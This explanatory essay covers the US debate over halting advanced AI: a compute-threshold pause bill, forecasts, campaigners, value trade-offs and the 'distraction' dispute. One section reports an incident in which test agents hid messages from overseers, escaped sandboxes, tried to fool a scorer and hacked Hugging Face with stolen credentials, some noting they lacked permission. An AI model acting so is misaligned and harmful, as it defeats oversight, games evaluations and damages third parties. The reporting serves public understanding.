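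Casar acknowledges that some critics oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy, but any agreement would need a way to verify that nobody was secretly training advanced systems.

#### The threshold of 10^25 operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the threshold applies to the total number in a training run. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Very large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

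Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The bill's threshold is 10^25, so it would cover GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above that threshold. The 2023 letter, by contrast, would have allowed companies to keep training models up to GPT-4's level.

The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, but there developers of models above it take on extra duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents. Using the same threshold to decide who must stop work has much larger consequences.

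A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. If a capability needs C operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, after t years it needs C/3^t. For GPT-4's level of performance, this gives:

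| Year | Operations needed | Share of the bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 200% |
| 2024 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |
| 2026 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7% |

A company could therefore now train a model as good as GPT-4 while staying far below the threshold. GPT-4 did not threaten humanity, but if a dangerous capability first requires 10^27 operations, developers could reach it below the threshold after about 4.2 years at the same rate. Epoch's estimate of the halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so this could take anywhere from about three to eight years. A pause would probably slow the fall in required compute, since researchers often find more efficient methods by running large experiments, but work below the threshold would continue.

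The threshold would stop work on many models that pose little danger today, and in a few years it might miss a very dangerous one. LawAI, a research group that works on AI law, warns that more efficient hardware and algorithms can make such thresholds obsolete. It still defends numerical limits, provided officials update them, because governments in every field have to set cutoffs on continuous quantities.

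To keep pace with a threefold annual fall, the limit would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^23 operations after four years. Eight leading AI chips from 2024 could perform roughly that many in a year, so officials would have to monitor a very large number of small laboratories and businesses. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence and propose international monitoring of anyone with more than eight such chips, along with a ban on publishing research that makes AI more efficient. Their proposal deals with the problem more fully than the bill does, but it would do much more harm to ordinary science.

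### Sanders's speech of 2 December

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that this had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was halting development of its most advanced models.

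Sanders listed dangers to jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but said the threat to human survival worried him most. He pointed to recent disruptions of air travel, banking and email. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he also repeated a statement by the Australian prime minister that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system. Such an incident gives much support to the case for a halt only if an agent acted against its developer's instructions, which is much closer to what MIRI fears. An AI-assisted attack by criminals calls for better defences and policing.

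Sanders also presented the public as being on his side. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll is directly relevant, but people who see a risk may not want a ban. His other evidence was weaker. He said voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to limit data centres, but Ballotpedia counted fewer, and the votes were not about superintelligence.

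Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That position is reasonable only if a halt does little harm, and delaying new treatments could lead to deaths. Casar has partly answered this objection by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. Specialised medical systems often need far fewer than 10^25 operations, but the bill would delay any discovery that depends on a larger general-purpose model.

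The current bill will expire with this Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still lack the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill, and in September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

### The campaigners

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Its volunteers lobby politicians and hold legal demonstrations in several countries.

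Stop AI, a smaller group from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

Irreplaceable, another campaign, models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check on the other. Its supporters did not need to understand missile design or agree on much else. In 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and voters approved a freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it.

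The US House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze in 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted one. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and historians still disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to that treaty.

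## Do the sides disagree about facts or about values?

The sides disagree about both facts and values. Someone who wants to halt advanced AI may expect a different future from someone who wants to fix welfare software first, in which case better evidence could bring them closer. But two people who expect the same future can still disagree about what a government owes to whom, which no experiment will settle.

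Four factual questions divide the sides most:

- **How soon could AI automate its own research?** If the answer is a few years, both a halt and a race look urgent.
- **How hard is it to make AI systems obey?** Amadori and colleagues find that nearly all experts who expect superintelligence soon agree that people could not control one built before researchers had solved this problem. Those who would race mostly expect a solution in time, and those who would stop do not.
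- **How fast do capabilities spread?** A national lead is worth less if rivals and criminals catch up within months, and a halt becomes harder to enforce.
- **Do institutions adapt in time?** If regulators and companies can learn from accidents, society can afford to make some mistakes.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

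Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

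The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. By that November, Kokotajlo's estimate was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. These forecasts are the judgements of a few people using a model they built, not survey results.

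His group relies partly on a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 METR found that this length doubled about every seven months. AI Futures put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026. The longest tasks METR could reliably measure that spring were roughly 16 hours. Starting from that length, models would reach a month of full-time work in about 14 months if the length doubled every four months, and in about two years if it doubled every seven.

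The choice of doubling time therefore can't explain why some forecasters say 2030 and others 2050. They disagree about whether the trend will last, and whether a model that completes long software tasks can also do research or run a business. FRI's definition of AGI is very demanding, so AI could automate much of AI research well before it meets that definition. FRI says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

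Forecasts of catastrophe vary even more. The median researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Amadori and colleagues cite estimates from a Wikipedia list that range from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to more than 95% for Yudkowsky. They put Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 50%, but he has elsewhere said 10 to 20%, so even one person's estimate may not be stable.

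To find out why people disagree so much, FRI had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups expected powerful AI eventually, but the sceptics thought it would take longer and that people would adapt along the way.

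### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed version of that sceptical forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI may transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, but that people should not treat it as "a separate species". They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

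Their prediction rests on three stages. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates them with legal research:

1. **Invention.** A company develops a better language model.
2. **Innovation.** Someone builds a useful research tool for lawyers with it.
3. **Diffusion.** Law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider most recent advances in generative AI to be inventions. Their diffusion is slower because firms have to reorganise their work, and because regulators and insurers move carefully where a mistake could kill someone. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. In a slide presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether products based on it are useful.

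Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to adapt. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little damage without access to money, machinery or weapons, and operators can limit that access and monitor what the system does. They want governments to build resilience, meaning many separate defences that keep a failure from spreading. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, because a fault in one company's system could then affect everyone.

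Critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for future systems that generalise and learn about as well as people do. Such systems would be AGI or very close to it. The dispute is partly over a label, but it matters for policy because readers may take "normal" to mean that today's laws will be enough. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not show whether it is true.

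A better objection is that law firms may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can use it the same day. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI companies already use their own systems to build better ones, and that American policy, which concentrates on public releases, largely ignores this. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, slow adoption everywhere else would delay the economic benefits without giving much protection from a loss of control.

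### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside one of these companies, with a model OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from hacking. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

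OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in May, using an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet through a flaw in that service, and around then an internal team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

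What followed took less than a week:

1. On 8 July agents rebuilt their message board by hiding messages in the names of folders. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those.
2. Agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it.
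3. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly exposed online, and shared them.
4. From 11 to 13 July agents combined credentials with unknown software flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also copied four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some noted that they were probably acting without permission but carried on. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found its flag.

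The agents then broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack, and disclosed its part on 21 July.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to search the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

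#### How each side reads it

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that OpenAI neglected basic engineering and that talk of rogue machines lets it avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The missed warnings support this harms-first reading, but negligence explains the agents' escape better than their later attack on another company. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

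Supporters of a pause focus on that second failure. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* complains that after the first break-in, OpenAI applied "duct tape" by fixing the software flaws and then resumed work with models that were still misaligned. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people worried about global catastrophes, says a loss of control could cause a catastrophe within one to ten years. The incident makes their premise about disobedience more plausible, but does little to support the further claim that AI will acquire lasting goals of its own.

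Scanlon and Egan's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026) treats the incident as evidence of a gap in national defence. It calls for laws requiring companies to report such incidents, and for federal tests to include models that companies use only internally. It also calls for more money for CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

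David Sacks drew almost the opposite lesson. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". He had a point about defenders, who may need to examine malicious code quickly. But he spoke before OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models, running with safeguards switched off. A rule that gave verified defenders fuller access would address his complaint without removing safeguards for everyone.

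The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the episode with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988. Five weeks later, officials announced an emergency response team with four part-time workers. The essay favors building such teams over banning experiments, and welcomes accidents that expose weaknesses with little damage. But by its own account, a working international network of response teams took until about 2005, and it concedes that nobody has that long now.

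People who refuse AI because of whom it serves would object to the same systems even if those systems had stayed in their sandboxes, so they have little reason to change their minds either way.

### What the sides value

Suppose everyone accepted the same forecast, including a 1% chance of catastrophe. They would still have to decide how to act on it.

**Certain and uncertain harm.** One way to set priorities is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability and address the largest result first. Many people also feel a stronger duty to known victims. Governments, for example, will spend more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of deaths in future accidents. An advocate of putting present harms first can therefore defend that priority while accepting forecasts of future harm from AI.

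Someone who cares about equality will think a thousand wrongful fraud accusations are worse if they fall on one minority than if they fall at random, because they deepen a disadvantage that people already suffer. In the texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare, DAIR wants to redistribute resources and power to marginalised communities, while Andreessen judges people by what they build. MIRI puts survival first, since no other value can be realised without it.

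**Future generations.** Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from being born. Some philosophers count those missing lives as an enormous loss. Others answer that nobody is wronged by never being born. Governments often take a middle course by discounting future benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one saved today.

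The sides may disagree about whom a government should protect. Officials who put national security first usually give priority to their own country's residents. A campaigner focused on present harms may think a government also owes something to the foreign workers who label data for its country's companies. People who fear extinction avoid part of this dispute because extinction would affect everyone, but American voters might still ask why they should bear most of the burden of a halt.

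Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should include every effort to reduce harm from AI, from biased software to catastrophe, and judge each on its merits. That would stop researchers from dismissing bias as outside their field. But the proposal doesn't include a way to compare the merits of different efforts, which requires answering the questions above.

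### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly spare a million people a serious injury. The second will slightly lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The example ignores all the programmes' other effects.

If an injury counts as some fraction *w* of a death, the programmes are equally good when:

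reduction in the chance of extinction = (1,000,000 × *w*) ÷ 8,000,000,000

If every injury counts as much as a death, *w* is 1 and the break-even reduction is 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. Other value judgements give very different results:

| What the government counts | Break-even reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each injury as a death | 0.0125 |
| Each injury as a hundredth of a death | 0.000125 |
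| Each injury as three deaths, because it falls on disadvantaged people | 0.0375 |
| Each injury as a death, and 80 billion future people as well as those alive | 0.0011 |
| Each injury as a death, and only a country's own 340 million residents, who would suffer all the injuries | 0.29 |

The highest figure is more than 2,000 times the lowest, although all five rows use the same facts about the two programmes.

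The calculation requires a number that nobody has, although the small size of these numbers may seem to favour the second programme. Officials could count injuries before and after the first programme, but they could not observe the chance of extinction falling from 5% to 4.9875%, because history happens only once. The second programme might even raise the risk, for example if its safety research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

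Disagreement about the size of the danger makes this worse. In FRI's 2023 discussions, the worried group's median estimate of the risk was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If each injury is counted as a death, the second programme breaks even on the worried group's estimate if it removes one part in 1,600 of the risk. On the sceptics' estimate, it would have to remove about a tenth.

People who put rights first hold, like Loi and colleagues, that benefits to others can't cancel out a violation of someone's rights, so they reject adding up benefits and harms across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that during a World Cup match, electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man's arm and is giving him painful shocks. Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many viewers lose a little pleasure.

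That example works because each viewer loses so little, whereas in an extinction each person loses their life. People also have a right not to have companies gamble with their lives without their consent. A rights-based view can therefore support a halt as well as a ban on discriminatory software. Its defenders still have to say how small a risk must be before imposing it is no longer wrong, since driving a car also puts strangers in danger.

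### Which disagreements could evidence shrink?

Of the disputed facts, the speed at which capabilities spread is the easiest to measure. Researchers can record when a leading model first passes a test and when an open-weight model does the same. OpenAI predicts that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon match the models that attacked Hugging Face, and independent testers can check this prediction.

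Evidence could also narrow the dispute about automated research. If AI companies' research sped up sharply while the rest of the economy changed slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would need a large exception. AI Futures would have to move its dates later if the length of tasks that models can complete stopped growing for a year or two. Outsiders can't follow either development from public releases alone. It would help if companies ran the standard safety tests on their best internal models every quarter, as Toner proposes.

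Evidence from today's models can settle only part of the argument about obedience. Scanlon and Egan cite METR's finding that at least one in six successes by frontier models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. If that share fell over several generations of more capable models, the case for a pause would be somewhat weaker. But a supporter of a pause could reply that the models had become better at hiding their cheating, and neither side would have to concede until testers had ways to detect it. In FRI's 2023 discussions, the most informative question participants found about events before 2030 was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would have closed only a small part of the gap between participants' views.

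Evidence such as how long Congress takes to require incident reports can partly show whether institutions adapt in time. In June 2026, weeks before the attack, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require them. But a government can handle ten small incidents well and still fail at a much larger one, so a good record would reassure some people more than others.

No measurement can show how to weigh injuries against deaths, or whether a government should consider the interests of people not yet born. But evidence can sometimes make those questions matter less. For instance, if testers found a reliable way to keep very capable systems under control, it would matter far less how many future people a government took into account.

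## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many people who put present harms first think that talk of extinction makes their work harder. Their complaint is partly about values, but it also rests on four factual claims:

- **Public concern.** People who hear that AI might kill everyone worry less about biased software or fake images.
- **Research.** Funders and talented researchers turn to preventing catastrophes and neglect the harms AI already causes.
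- **Legislation.** Lawmakers spend their limited time on hypothetical dangers.
- **Flattery.** A company that says its product could end humanity also makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful.

### Who makes the charge, and who rejects it

The best-known version of this argument is a reply to the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wrote the reply, which DAIR (2023) published within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, stole data and concentrated power in a few hands. They also thought that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead people to blame machines for what their builders do.

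Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of those experts: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Later that year, Joy Buolamwini said that talk of hypothetical harms shifts money and legislative attention away from present ones.

The charge soon spread beyond AI ethics. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A British House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The nearer dangers it listed included cyberattacks and terrorist content, so it only partly sided with those who put present harms first. It also accepted that nobody could rule out a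 catastrophe.

The claim that extinction warnings flatter AI companies draws on who signs them. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Some critics also suspect companies of seeking rules that favour them. A warning may well help a company impress investors, but it can still be true. Such warnings have not won the companies public trust, either. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans tend not to believe that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more of them want the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

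*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other rather than compete. This is plausible, since a person who stops trusting AI companies for one reason may start to doubt them on other matters. The post's main evidence is an experiment.

### What happens to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw public concern away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

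Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. This table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Bold marks the results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses (69 across the three studies):

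| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | not asked | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and in February they also raised concern about immediate harm. In June, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

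Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in May, suggests distraction. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A P value is the probability of seeing a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The larger June study found no such fall, but it wasn't an exact repeat, because participants rated all the statements in June and only one about each kind of outcome in May. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

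Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern only right after people had read a few headlines, so they could not show the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could rate every danger highly, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. Hoes and Gilardi could not observe this displacement because they chose what people read. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

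Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If the paper is right, campaigners who fear extinction have good reason to talk about present harms more often.

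### Money and legislators' time

There seems to be no comparable study of research funding or legislation, where the charge of distraction is more plausible because budgets and debating time are limited.

Publicly disclosed grants do not suggest that harms-first groups suddenly lost funding in 2023, when the warnings became prominent. In August that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

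These grants show little about the longer term, and the groups might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not compare the two fields' funding, though they suggest it may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields. A useful study would follow funders that support both kinds of research, such as government science agencies, because money from a donor who cares only about extinction was probably never available for studies of bias.

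The evidence on legislation is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as frontier models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects closely related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on present harms.

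Roytburg and Miller claim that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. Their example is the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, but that report has a section on bias.

The setbacks for harms-first rules since then have mostly had other causes. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 because he considered it a barrier to innovation, which ended its measures on both kinds of danger. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems after technical standards ran late and businesses asked for lighter rules. In both cases the harms-first side lost to people who wanted less regulation and were not trying to make room for laws against extinction.

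Congress may now provide a better test of this question. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals for next year, which include federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". None of these is mainly about discrimination. But incident reports would also cover attacks that have already happened, such as the one on Hugging Face, so they are hard to classify as a response to either present harms or extinction risk. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, a typical harms-first concern.

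Researchers could settle the question by counting hearings and bills on each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023. They would also need to check whether bills on discrimination failed because legislators ran out of time or because the bills lacked the votes to pass.

### How separate are the researchers?

Two studies suggest that safety researchers and ethics researchers mostly work apart. If safety research took people away from ethics research, one might expect the two groups to compete closely.

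Roytburg and Miller used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329. About 45% of the selected papers used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% used both. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 21.5%. By this measure, the gap between the fields is real but moderate.

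Their claim that the connection is extremely fragile has less support. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, compared with 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. After the researchers removed the 50 best-connected authors, the figure fell to 13.2% with the real labels and 14.1% with the shuffled ones. Most of this fragility comes from a few people writing with many others, and it has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

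Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what papers from the two fields contain, taking the safety papers from an existing dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field, and "integration" measures how far it combines the ideas of both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high:

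| Engagement | Integration | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's name for it | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Low | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that fear of future threats distracts from present harm, but only 1.48% of ethics papers did so. The dispute is prominent in open letters and on social media but rare in academic papers.

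"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. A researcher writing about hidden flaws in a model's training data may leave out discrimination simply because it is a different topic.

The numbers for the three small groups are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the AI model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the improved agreement is a weaker check than two independent readings.

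Neither study shows that one field grew at the other's expense. Two fields may share few authors because their students and funding come from different sources, in which case neither takes much from the other. Separation can still hinder both fields, because researchers may solve the same problem twice or miss one that involves both.

#### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together on problems that both fields already have, without requiring the fields to merge or agree on values. One such problem is that tests of AI systems often fail to measure what their designers intend. Ethics researchers complain that the designers of many benchmarks never define what they are measuring. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may detect only whether the sentence contains a word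 like "not".

Another shared problem is that safeguards can interfere with each other. Methods that reduce toxic language in a model's output have made some models more biased against marginalised groups. An engineer who tested only for toxic language would count such a model as improved. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that would catch such problems by requiring a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

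The main objection to cooperation is that it can weaken a demand that ought to stay uncompromising. For example, the police might use a joint project on reliable face recognition to defend a technology that campaigners want banned. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this danger and accept that confrontation may sometimes work better. The objection is convincing for people who refuse a system outright, but much less so for shared work on testing, because campaigners can use better tests to show that a system does harm. Having problems in common also doesn't settle how much money each field should get, which is what much of the quarrel is about.

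### What the polls found

Recent American polls suggest that many people worry about present and future dangers at the same time. How they rank those dangers depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

The simplest method is to ask people about each danger separately. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults online over six days in August 2025. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". Two-thirds feared that people would give up relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about the electricity AI needs. Nobody had to choose between these worries, so the results measure how common each one is but not which matters most to people.

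In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked adults how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Fear of losing control therefore coexists with concern about jobs, as Hoes and Gilardi's results would suggest. But a single poll can't show whether either concern would be higher without the other.

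The poll's results also depend on the options it offered. None of the six goals that the Los Angeles Times reports is about discrimination or surveillance, two of the main concerns of people who put present harms first, so neither could have come top.

#### Too fast, or not sure?

The same poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result from 17 to 23 February, when people could also answer "not sure":

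| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly / too fast | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace / about right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly / too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | no figure reported |

The share who want slower progress barely differs, so that finding looks reliable. People without a firm opinion may have chosen one of the other answers when "not sure" was not an option, although some may have changed their minds between February and September.

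Far fewer people want to stop AI than want to slow it. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026 and found very few who wanted to stop it completely. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI "until safety is proven". The two results are compatible because the institute asked only about advanced AI and offered a temporary halt, and few people would say they want companies to continue before AI is known to be safe.

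Questions about China show the largest effect of wording:

- In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half rated competition with China as highly important.
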